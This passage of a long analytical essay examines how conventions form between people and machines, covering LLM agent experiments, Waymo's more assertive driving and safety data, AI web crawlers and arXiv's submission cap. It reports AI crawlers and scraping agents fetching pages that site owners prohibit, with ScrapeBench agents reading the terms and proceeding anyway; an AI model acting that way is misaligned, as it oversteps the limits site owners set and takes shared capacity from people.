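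Bin Tareaf found better evidence of memorised behaviour in a bargaining game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In one version, rejecting an offer earned a guaranteed 40 points, so it made sense to reject anything lower. Only one of the twelve models used 40 as its cutoff. Another used about 30, close to people's usual cutoff when rejection earns nothing, and so lost points by accepting offers of 33 and 37. Whether a model could name an experiment did not predict how it behaved, which weakens the case for Barrie and Törnberg's method of testing for memorisation by asking the model.

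SILICA also measured tipping points. Two models changed convention when 20 per cent of the agents were committed to a new name, and five needed 30 or 40 per cent. Two more did not change even at 40 per cent, the largest share tested. Bin Tareaf concludes that no model matched the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. The comparison is coarse because each figure is the smallest tested share that worked, so the true threshold may be somewhat lower. The models still clearly differed, and details of the prompt can matter as much as the model. One model stopped forming conventions when the description of its character appeared as a table instead of a sentence.

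All these groups paired their members at random, which real populations do not. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a language model whether to share a post, given how many of the accounts it followed had done so. The model almost never shared the post when two of ten accounts had, but it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A tipping share measured in one kind of network may therefore be wrong for another. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated agents that copied the majority around them while a committed minority moved through the network. Even a little movement sharply lowered the share needed to tip the convention, and in many set-ups the minority always won in the end.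 A taxi fleet also moves around, but it cannot change residents' conventions just by driving past them.

### People and agents in the same group

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a mixed population. Each group had 24 members, some of them people and the rest agents running the language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In each of 40 rounds, every member had a new partner, and both wrote one English sentence describing the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. The human players earned more when the score was higher. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents, if any, were in the group.

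The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity of the sentences in the last round:

| Share of agents | Agents | People | Final agreement | Compared with people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | 3 | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 8 | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 18 | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

With three agents in the group, agreement rose and people supplied the terms. The agents appeared to move towards the people's way of describing the figure more than the reverse, though three agents are too few to be sure. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, people moved towards the agents more than the reverse, but neither side moved far enough for the group to agree. When agents made up three quarters, the group agreed again, this time on the agents' terms. The group with three agents talked about a sitting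 rabbit, while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares and almost never made comparisons with real things.

Chen and colleagues trace the agents' influence to two features. Before anyone had met a partner, the agents' sentences were already much more alike than the people's, because the same model produced them all. The agents also changed their wording less from round to round. People searching for agreement therefore kept encountering the same kind of sentence. The agents did not have to be persuasive or coordinate with each other. A fleet of cars with identical software would have the same advantage on the road, because everyone who met one of its cars would see the same behavior.

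To test the role of steadiness, the researchers changed the instructions for the eight agents in the one-third condition. When some agents were told to keep their own style and avoid adopting a partner's expressions, agreement fell by a further 9.6 per cent compared with the ordinary agents. The ratio of the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions to their influence on the wording more than doubled, from 0.60 to 1.30. In another group, agents were told to imitate their partners. Agreement did not change significantly, and the ratio fell to 0.34. Stubborn agents thus made the group worse at its task but gained more say over the content. If a similar trade-off holds for priority, an operator could gain from assertive machines even as encounters in general become less orderly.

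People's questionnaire answers suggest that they went along with the agents without much enthusiasm. Those in the 75 per cent group agreed less with the final description than those in the 12.5 per cent group. At the lower shares, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, but at 75 per cent they were more willing. The regression suggests a possible reason. People were more willing to adopt sentences close to what the whole group was saying, and at 75 per cent most of the group were agents.

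Chen and colleagues ran only one group per condition, with 127 people in all, and the group where the agents prevailed had only six people. Members of a group influence each other, so 24 sentences from one group are not 24 independent observations, and the reported significance tests don't measure how much two groups with the same mix would differ. When the researchers replaced the eight agents with a smaller version of the model, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725. Chen and colleagues believe the weaker agents were too inconsistent to pull people towards them. They may be right, but ordinary variation between groups could account for some of the increase. The dip in the middle and the recovery at 75 per cent need to be replicated with many groups before anyone relies on the percentages.

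The agents also ran on a model far less capable than the models companies now deploy. If capability makes agents steadier, newer ones might prevail while making up a smaller share of a group. But language models are not steady in general. In Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj's *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), players had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target without seeing each other's choices. Some people kept the same number for a whole game and let the others adjust, which made the task easier. No language model did this. The models kept changing their numbers and overshooting the target. Maini and colleagues then trained one model to keep its number more often, so developers can make an agent steadier through training.

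### When somebody has to lose

In the naming game, both players gain from a match whichever name they use, and a player who gives up a favourite word has no lasting loss. The resulting conventions meet even David Lewis's strict definition, unlike any rule about who yields at the skip. Flint Ashery and colleagues leave unequal payoffs to future work, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out differences in power. No group experiment has yet had people and machines compete over who goes first.

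The mathematics gives some idea of what conflict would change. In the naming game, people switch when more than half of the encounters they remember favour the new name. At the skip, the tipping point for one person depends on the harshness of conflict. Suppose that people remember 12 encounters with machines, that the convention is people-first, and that a fifth of the machines then start to insist every time:

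| Game | Contrary encounters that change a player's mind | Players who switch at first |
|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 7 of 12 | about 1% |
| Skip, harsh conflict (V = 2, C = 10) | 3 of 12 | 44% |
| Skip, mild conflict (V = 8, C = 10) | 10 of 12 | less than 0.001% |

When a clash is very harmful, three refusals are enough to make a person wait. Machines that aren't already committed to insisting, if they learn in the same way and have the same stakes, start to insist only after at least ten of the last 12 people gave way. If a fifth of machines are committed, the process stalls with almost half of people waiting. If a quarter are committed, it continues until all the machines insist. In the mild conflict, more than half would have to be committed for that to happen. Conflict of interest should therefore make it easier to get people to wait for cars than to change a word, and harder to get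 them to wait for slow delivery robots than to change a word. These results are calculated from the model using invented payoffs, not found in an experiment.

Deference also spreads differently from words. When someone adopts a new name and uses it with the next person, that person has more reason to adopt it too. Starting to wait for cars gives other people no such reason to wait, and only encourages machines that can learn. If the machines never adapt, there is no tipping point, and the share of people who wait follows the share of machines that insist on going first. People would still learn from watching or hearing about each other's encounters, but there would be no chain reaction among them like the one in the naming game.

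Resentment might slow the process. People in the mixed groups were reluctant to adopt an AI's words even though they had nothing to lose by it, and the students who played chicken against an aggressive program kept crashing into it when giving way would have earned them more. It is uncertain whether such resistance would last in a group. The nearest evidence is *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020), which studied groups whose preferences gradually turned against an established norm. It tested the theory that pressure to conform can keep a harmful norm in place until enough people abandon it. Fear of a collision could similarly sustain a machine-first convention even if most people disliked it.

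## Robots on streets and pavements

Since 2025, Waymo has deliberately made its driverless taxis quicker to go first. They still injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would over the same distance. It is less clear whether people now give way to them more often, because the public records cover crashes and complaints and rarely show who waited for whom.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its fleet is large enough for people to form habits around its cars. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas in August 2026, up from about 700 early in 2025, and was providing about 500,000 paid trips a week.

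### From very cautious to "confidently assertive"

Google's engineers thought their self-driving cars were too timid ten years before the change in the cars' driving became obvious. In 2015 the project's leader, Chris Urmson, called the prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be", Fortune (2015) reported. They stopped completely at stop signs, braked for minor threats and never crossed a double yellow line. Human drivers had rear-ended them in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars were so cautious. Google was already working on making the cars drive more like people, so that they would pause less and creep forward somewhat at stop signs.

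Waymo's cars were polite to other drivers for years. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes what San Francisco's drivers had got used to. Waymos let in anyone who needed to get around a car turning left. If a Waymo and another driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo waited, so drivers who knew this could always go first. When two human drivers tie at a four-way stop, the more assertive one usually goes first, Bindley said in Connecticut Public's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025).

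During 2025 passengers and neighbours noticed that this had changed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Waymos now cross the double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

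The new style covers several kinds of behaviour, and only some of them take anything from other people:

| Reported behaviour | Does anyone else lose by it? |
|---|---|
| Going at a four-way stop after arriving first | No, the car takes its own turn |
| Setting off alongside another car at a four-way stop to avoid waiting for its own turn | Yes, whoever should have gone next |
| Accelerating as soon as a pedestrian has passed the front of the car | The pedestrian goes first, but with less room for error |
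| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | Only if someone is coming the other way |
| Making a U-turn where a sign forbids it | Not necessarily |

A considerate driver who reached the junction first would also go first, so a Waymo that does this has only given up an unusual courtesy. But the cars would be fully assertive agents if they regularly set off out of turn. Bindley describes one incident each of the out-of-turn start, the acceleration behind a pedestrian and the illegal U-turn, which shows that they happen but not how often.

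In 2025 William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who has followed driverless cars for longer than most, took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter on a Waymo ride to show how the cars' driving had changed. Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* reports that their car began to roll forward at a crossing before the pedestrian had reached the far pavement. SFist's account of the ride noted that most human drivers do this too, although it is technically against the rules. Riggs said he was seeing more anticipation and assertiveness in general.

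David Margines, another of Waymo's product managers, defended the new style on grounds of safety. He told the Chronicle that an assertive driver is more predictable because other people on the road know what to expect. Predictability does help, since clashes at the skip are most likely when neither side knows what the other will do, and a car that sometimes waits when it is entitled to go leaves everyone guessing. But a car that always waits is just as predictable as one that always takes its turn, so his argument supports driving consistently, whether or not the style is assertive.

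Ludwick's point about disruption is stronger, though it doesn't justify everything the company has done. Waymos blocked junctions in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours, The Star reports. In December 2025 a power cut left nearly 1,600 of them motionless for at least two minutes. Both incidents came after the change in driving style, and residents who wrote in for Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) were still describing cars that froze at minor obstacles. A car that stops because its software cannot interpret the scene has a different problem from one that yields too readily. Going round a parked truck helps traffic, but moving off a second earlier behind a pedestrian seems to do little for anyone except the passenger.

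Passengers, who provide Waymo's revenue, do benefit. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, told Bindley that she used to avoid taking them downtown because they got stuck, but now finds them as good as an Uber. Marc Schreiber, who was on foot when a Waymo accelerated just behind him, preferred the way they drove before.

### A pedestrian who hesitated

Even before 2025, Waymo's cars were not always as courteous to pedestrians as they were to other drivers. In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested them at a marked crossing he used every day. He stepped off the kerb, looked at the approaching car and waited to see if it would stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he recorded more than a dozen driving past in one week. The speed limit was 35 miles per hour, and some cars passed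 while he was stranded on the small island in the middle, according to the extract in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*.

A summary in Best of AI's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* (2025) reports that about 30 per cent of the cars stopped. If that figure covers the same attempts as the dozen or more failures, Fowler tried about twenty times, and with so few attempts the true stopping rate at that crossing could easily have been 15 or 50 per cent. He also knew what he was testing. To tell whether the Waymos were pushier than human drivers, someone would have to repeat the test with human drivers on the same road.

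According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward movement, and might not stop if cars in the next lane don't. Fowler answered that California law requires drivers to stop for a person in a crosswalk, whatever they think that person intends to do.

The reply shows how a machine-first convention could sustain itself without anyone at the company choosing it. Fowler took one step and stopped, as a careful person would when a car is coming at 35 miles per hour, but someone waiting for a friend might do the same. If the car stops only for pedestrians who keep walking, the pedestrian has to make the dangerous move first. With the payoffs used for the skip (V = 2 and C = 10), that makes sense only if the pedestrian expects the car to stop more than 80 per cent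 of the time. A pedestrian who expects it to stop 30 per cent of the time stays put, the software classes that as a lack of intent to cross, and the next pedestrian sees another car drive past.

Copying the cars in the next lane has a similar effect. Millard-Ball observes that pedestrians on most streets already yield to cars, even when they have the right of way. Software that accurately predicts what people do on such a street will predict that they wait. It would then extend this convention to self-driving cars, perhaps more consistently than human drivers have followed it. This is an inference from Waymo's explanation, and the company has not published enough about its software to test it.

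Waymo's robotaxis have also caused problems for school crossing guards and children. NBC Bay Area surveyed 30 crossing guards in San Francisco in 2024, and complaints from guards who said that Waymos had nearly hit them led to a meeting between the company and the city. In Austin, the school district had counted 20 Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses by December 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Every American state requires traffic to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, so the duty to stop does not depend on judging anyone's intentions.

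The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* connects these failures with the more assertive style. The link is plausible, since a car that has learned to go round a stopped truck might also go round a stopped bus, but it doesn't fit the incident that prompted the federal investigation very well. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The car had not been waiting behind the bus, and the software may simply have applied the rule incorrectly when approaching from that angle.

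### Far fewer injuries

Set against these accounts is a very good safety record. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Over that distance they were in 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than its benchmark for human drivers. The underlying counts from Waymo are small:

| Crashes that caused an injury and involved | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
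|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| A cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| A motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

To get the expected figures, Waymo's researchers start from police reports of injury crashes in the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways. They divide the number of crashes by the miles that people drove there and raise the rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Then they give more weight to the districts where Waymos drive most, since busy streets are riskier, and multiply by Waymo's mileage. By this estimate, human drivers would have one injury crash with a pedestrian about every 2.9 million miles. Waymo's cars had one every 39 million, including crashes that were somebody else's fault.

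The conclusion does not depend much on these choices. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the expected number would fall from 93 to about 63, and the reduction from 93 to 89 per cent. Seven is a small number, so chance could have affected it, but even if the cars' true rate were twice as high, they would still injure pedestrians about 85 per cent less often. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is less useful for comparing a Waymo with a sober, attentive driver. The company also cannot adjust for the time of day.

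Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently checked Waymo's crash record. After excluding duplicate reports and scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police, they counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco, the overall reduction was only 35 per cent.

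The institute's data end in 2024, so they cover the earlier, more polite cars. The best evidence on the assertive ones is the trend in Waymo's own figures. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that the reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians was 92 per cent at the end of 2025. Six months and roughly 100 million miles later, it was 93 per cent. If the new style had made the cars much more dangerous to pedestrians, the reduction should have shrunk.

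Whole cities have not become noticeably safer. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) points out that San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and that deaths went from 26 to 27. But these totals cover everyone who drives in the city, so even a very safe fleet would barely change them while it makes up a small part of the traffic. Many other things also changed over those two years.

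### What a crash count leaves out

Waymo's comparison includes only collisions in which something touches the Waymo. No car touched Fowler, so a week in which he repeatedly failed to cross the road would not appear in the data. Nor would a cyclist braking hard to avoid a car that pulls out, or a pedestrian jumping back onto the kerb.

CNN (2026) searched police reports, calls for service and city council meeting records for problems that crash data miss, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos had difficulties. The cars drove on the wrong side of the road, strayed onto light rail tracks and obstructed ambulances and fire engines. According to SFist's (2026) summary, some had failed to yield to pedestrians, and San Franciscans described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren and wheelchair users. One cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered when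 she collided with Waymos blocking a bike lane.

Waymo answered that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is surely right, but the full number is unknown because CNN found only incidents that somebody had reported. Federal and state rules do not require the company to track near misses fully, and an Arizona bill that would have made companies report them failed. CNN's count therefore shows what kinds of trouble occur, but not whether they are becoming more common or whether human drivers cause them less often.

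Complaints are also lopsided, because pedestrians may ring the city when they have to wait for a Waymo but not when one lets them cross. Even if the cars gave way to people 99 times in 100, the public record would consist largely of the times they didn't.

The safety record and the complaints are compatible, because a collision requires both parties to insist on going first. At the skip, a convention that the cyclist always waits, or always goes first, would prevent collisions. We would therefore expect the crash rate to fall whether people had learned to stay out of the machines' way or the machines had learned to stay out of theirs.

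Unlike the cars in the simple game, Waymo's cars can behave as though they will go first and still brake or swerve at the last moment if a person steps out. The company has shown CNN videos of them doing so. Such a car usually goes first without hurting anyone. This is in effect a bluff, and it works as long as people do not rely on the car to brake. When people do rely on it, they may test it deliberately, as volunteers did with the safety system in Soni and Fox's experiment. Testing a car on a public road is much more dangerous, so most pedestrians will presumably keep waiting.

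### Do people take advantage of the cars?

Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to walk out in front of driverless cars once they knew that the cars would stop. Some people have played tricks on Waymos, such as putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Bindley compares the old Waymo to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but her examples are of drivers accepting a courtesy at a junction. Neither the pranks nor her examples show how often people push in.

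Crash reports give some data on how human drivers respond to driverless cars, but only when the response ends in a crash. Waymo reported 78 serious crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, according to Understanding AI. Six of the 48 Waymos were yielding at the time. In Waymo's own data, its cars improve least on human drivers in rear-end crashes. They were in 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of 48 per cent. The reduction for crashes between vehicles at junctions is 96 per cent.

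A driver who hits a yielding car from behind was probably following too closely or looking elsewhere. Still, the pattern shows a risk of yielding that the two-player game omits. The driver behind may not be prepared for a stop that most human drivers would not have made. This gives some support to Margines's claim that blending in is safer. It applies best to unexpected stops in moving traffic, and less to stops at marked crossings, which the driver behind should expect.

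These collision figures don't show whether drivers cut in front of Waymos more than they cut in front of each other, as Song's model predicts, or whether they did so less once the cars became assertive. To find out, someone would also have to count the gaps that drivers cut into.

### On the pavement

In theory, the less a collision with a delivery robot would harm someone, the more reason they have to insist on going first. A clash with a slow, light robot does little harm to most walkers, but it could tip a wheelchair user over or push them into the road. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that going first is worth 2 to either person, while the harm from a collision is 2.5 for the walker and could be 10 for the wheelchair user. The walker should then insist if the robot gives way more than 20 per cent of the time, and the wheelchair user only if it gives way more than 80 per cent of the time.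 If the robot yielded in half of its encounters, walkers would go first and wheelchair users would wait. An average over all pedestrians would hide any difference of this sort.

A robot that stops on the pavement may block people rather than give way to them. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. Someone on foot could have stepped onto the kerb beside the robot. For Ackerman the ramp was the contested resource, and the robot kept it by standing still. The university paused the trial after she made the incident public. The Waymos in the San Francisco bike lane raise the same problem, because a cyclist has to find a way round a stationary car.

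In most of these encounters each party watches the other and adjusts, but a blind pedestrian may not know that a quiet robot is there until a cane or a foot touches it. Blind people cannot see the robot slow down or edge forward, so they have little chance to learn what it will do. If the convention were that people step aside for robots, blind people often could not follow it. A fair test of a pavement robot would therefore count its encounters with blind people and wheelchair users separately, and would record a blocked ramp as a failure to yield even if the robot never moved.

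### What a shift would look like

Repeated observations of contested encounters at the same places could help show whether people are coming to accept machine priority. A camera at a crossing could record each time a person and a driverless car were due to arrive together, and who went first. If people were coming to accept machine priority, the share who wait would have to rise over time. That rise would not be enough evidence on its own, because a software update that stops the cars from yielding can also make people wait more from one day to the next. A convention depends on what people expect, so a more telling sign would be people hanging back even when the car has already slowed down for them.

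The best test would be for Waymo to make its cars more deferential again. If pedestrians went back to crossing first within a few days, they had only been reacting to what each car did, but if they kept waiting for months, the habit no longer depended on how the cars behaved.

Measuring spillover requires separate data on how people treat each other when no machine is around. For example, drivers who have got used to Waymos setting off early might start doing the same to pedestrians. To rule out other causes, researchers would have to compare streets where the fleet operates with similar streets where it does not, before and after the service begins.

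Researchers would need about 1,560 independent encounters in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in the share of people who wait, at the usual significance level. In practice they would need more, because encounters at the same crossing resemble each other. Waymo's cars make half a million paid trips a week, so they probably pass that many contested crossings in a day. The company could use its cars' camera footage to work out who yielded at each one, but its published safety data cover only miles and crashes.

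Outsiders can also do the counting if they start before the cars arrive. It is too late to record how people in San Francisco behaved before then, but Waymo is preparing to launch in London and Munich. Filming ordinary crossings there for a few weeks before the service opens would provide a baseline.

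## Software agents using shared online capacity

People and software agents also compete for website capacity and moderators' attention. Each page requested by a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, takes up server time, and each paper someone writes with AI takes up moderators' time. There used to be enough of both, mainly because most crawlers did what website owners asked and writing a paper took months. These restraints are weaker now, so people lose out, but they can rarely tell what displaced them. Only part of the theory of conventions therefore applies.

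### A request that crawlers can ignore

A website owner can place a plain-text file called robots.txt at the root of the site, naming crawlers and listing the pages that each should avoid. For example, an owner can write `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` to ask OpenAI's crawler to stay away from the whole site. The file does not prevent GPTBot from fetching the pages. Search Engine World calls it "a convention, not a lock", and explains that search crawlers such as Google's obey it because their operators' business depends on trust.

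A hypothetical example shows why this arrangement could last. Suppose a crawler gains 2 from each visit if it obeys the file, and 3 if it ignores the file, until the owner notices and blocks it for good. Over ten visits, obeying yields 20, so ignoring the file yields more only if the owner takes at least seven visits to notice. A search engine returns to the same sites for years, so it would lose a lot by being blocked. A company collecting text to train a model may need a page only once, in which case it gains more by ignoring the file.

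Website owners also need a reason to let crawlers in, and search engines gave them one by sending visitors. In early 2026, Anthropic's ClaudeBot fetched 20,583 pages for every visitor it sent back, according to TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network*. The data come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites.

### Which crawlers comply

Early studies of AI crawlers were fairly reassuring. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites two of them. One found moderate compliance with robots.txt, with some of the violations coming from programs that used another crawler's name. The other found that the major AI crawlers generally respected the file. A controlled study of 36 websites over 40 days by Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) then found that bots complied less when the rules were stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.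 Many of these bots may have been obeying only when the rules barely limited what they could do.

More recent figures come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access and so has an interest in the problem. It found that in the first half of 2026, 15 per cent of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*, a marketing agency's summary, gives figures for individual bots. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, broke the rules on about half of the European sites that named it. For Anthropic's Claude-User, the figure was 9 per cent of sites in Europe and 26 per cent in North America. PPC Land warns that a newer bot may have a low figure because it is too obscure to have broken many rules.

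According to PPC Land, OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes the same view of its own fetcher. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. That is hard to reconcile with TollBit's figures for Claude-User, unless other programs were using its name or the bot was using outdated copies of the file.

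OpenAI's argument has some merit, because people don't consult robots.txt before they open a page in a browser, and a fetch on someone's behalf may replace a visit they would have made. But one question can lead an agent to open many more pages than its user would have, and a site owner who blocks ChatGPT-User by name in robots.txt has evidently considered this case and refused. OpenAI had earlier decided on its own to remove its language about ChatGPT-User complying with robots.txt, just as Waymo decided on its own to change its cars' driving style.

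An agent may read the rules and still break them. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested AI agents on collecting data from websites, including some that explicitly prohibit it. The agent based on OpenAI's GPT fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8 per cent of the time, yet complied in only 14.2 per cent of cases. In 69.7 per cent of the cases where agents gave a reason for going ahead on a prohibited site, they cited robots.txt as allowing it and disregarded the terms. They treated the absence of a request to stay out as permission. Every copy of a model is likely to misread the rules in the same way.

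### Crowding a server

A busy website keeps copies of recently requested pages in a cache, which can deliver them quickly. If a page is not in the cache, the request goes to the slower main server, which is called a cache miss. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how AI search agents retrieve pages, cites a test in which researchers added AI traffic to a cache. The share of requests that missed doubled when AI traffic reached a quarter of the total, and tripled when all traffic came from AI.

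Suppose that 10 per cent of requests miss the cache when only people use the site, and 30 per cent miss when only AI agents do. If neither kind of traffic affected the other, 15 per cent of requests would miss when a quarter of them came from AI agents, but the test implies 20 per cent. The agents presumably request pages that few people read, which push popular pages out of the cache and slow down people's requests too. A public reference site such as Wikipedia should be especially exposed, because it has millions of articles that hardly anyone opens on a given day.

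Delays also grow faster than traffic. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a server that can handle 100 requests a second and receives r of them answers each in an average of 1/(100 − r) seconds. If people send 50 requests a second, the average is 0.02 seconds. If crawlers add 40 a second, it rises to 0.1 seconds, and if they add 49 instead, it rises to 1 second. Those nine extra requests a second multiply the delay by ten, although no single one looks harmful.

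### How website owners have responded

Many website owners now use robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay out. The figure in Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* comes from a count of 11,100 popular landing pages by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services. Robots.txt keeps out only the crawlers that obey it. An owner can also have a network company block a crawler's requests before they reach the site, which is more effective as long as the company can recognise the crawler.

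Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025) describes a tool that lists each crawler that has requested pages forbidden by a site's robots.txt file, its operator and how often it broke the rules. This helps restore the threat that made search engines follow robots.txt. The tool also checks whether the file contains Content Signals, newer instructions that let an owner state separate preferences for AI training, search and AI input.

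Site owners seem to care about what they get in return. According to TechnologyChecker, they block training bots more than bots that answer people's questions, but the number of rules that explicitly allow GPTBot tripled in a year. Charging for access would give crawler operators a reason to fetch less, if the site can block those that refuse to pay. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* mentions other proposals, in which agents would retrieve passages that publishers choose to offer instead of retrieving whole pages.

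Website owners who block unfamiliar crawlers also shut out those that obey the rules. Suppose that an owner gains 1 from each unfamiliar crawler that obeys the rules and loses 4 from each that ignores them. If the owner cannot tell them apart and expects more than one in five to ignore the rules, the owner does best to block them all. Blocked crawlers then gain nothing by obeying, so some may disguise themselves, which gives the owner more reason to keep blocking. This may affect well-known companies less. *Is Misinformation More Open?* summarises an older study of more than 7,500 websites, which found that robots.txt files more often allowed the crawlers of popular search engines, in line with their market share.

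### Two papers a month

The other scarce resource is the attention of people who check what others submit. On arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers before peer review, volunteer moderators look at submissions before they appear. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the limit and gave these figures for submissions:

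| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions grew by about 10 per cent a year over the first eight years and about 40 per cent a year over the last two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Before the surge, Scientific American counted only about 200 moderators, some handling up to 30 papers a day.

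In the past, arXiv had little need for a convention limiting how much people submitted. Boboris explains that people could produce independent papers only so quickly, and that moderators stepped in when somebody went far beyond that limit. AI has removed the limit and made bad papers harder to spot. Singh (2025) argues that polished presentation is a less reliable sign of quality than it used to be, because language models can produce papers that look scholarly but lack substance.

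The conflict here is between authors, most of whom may use AI to some extent. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait for days or weeks.

arXiv had already tried narrower measures. In the autumn of 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science without prior peer review, and in January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. A later rule threatens authors with a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output. That requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). Authors who remove such traces, or whose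 AI model leaves none, are safe from it.

In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have reduced submissions, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But it doesn't limit the total, because any number of new people can submit. At two papers each, 21,076 people could have submitted all of October's papers.

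A paper counts only towards the cap of the person who submits it. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round this by having different co-authors submit. A team of twenty can post 40 papers a month this way, compared with two for someone who works alone. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy who drafted her argument with Claude, points out that paper mills (businesses that mass-produce papers) can rotate submitters too. She thinks the cap will burden people such as students posting thesis chapters and laboratories that finish three papers at once. Rejected papers also count, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of the submitter's monthly allowance.

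Avasthi wants machines to do more of the checking, and faster treatment for papers that include their data, code and a record of how the authors used AI. That would target bad papers more directly than a cap does. However, the tools that write the papers can also write code and plausible records, so how long the check would stay reliable is uncertain. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools, which is a reasonable defence if the cap is temporary.

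### Giving way without knowing it

Neither case has quite the structure of the encounter at the skip:

| | Gap in the road | Website | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result if everyone insists** | Collision | Slow or missing pages | Long waits |
| **Can the machine's side see whom it displaces?** | Usually | No | No |
| **Can the displaced person refuse to wait?** | Yes, at some risk | Only by leaving | Only by withdrawing the paper |
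| **Who can deny access?** | Either party | The site's owner | arXiv |

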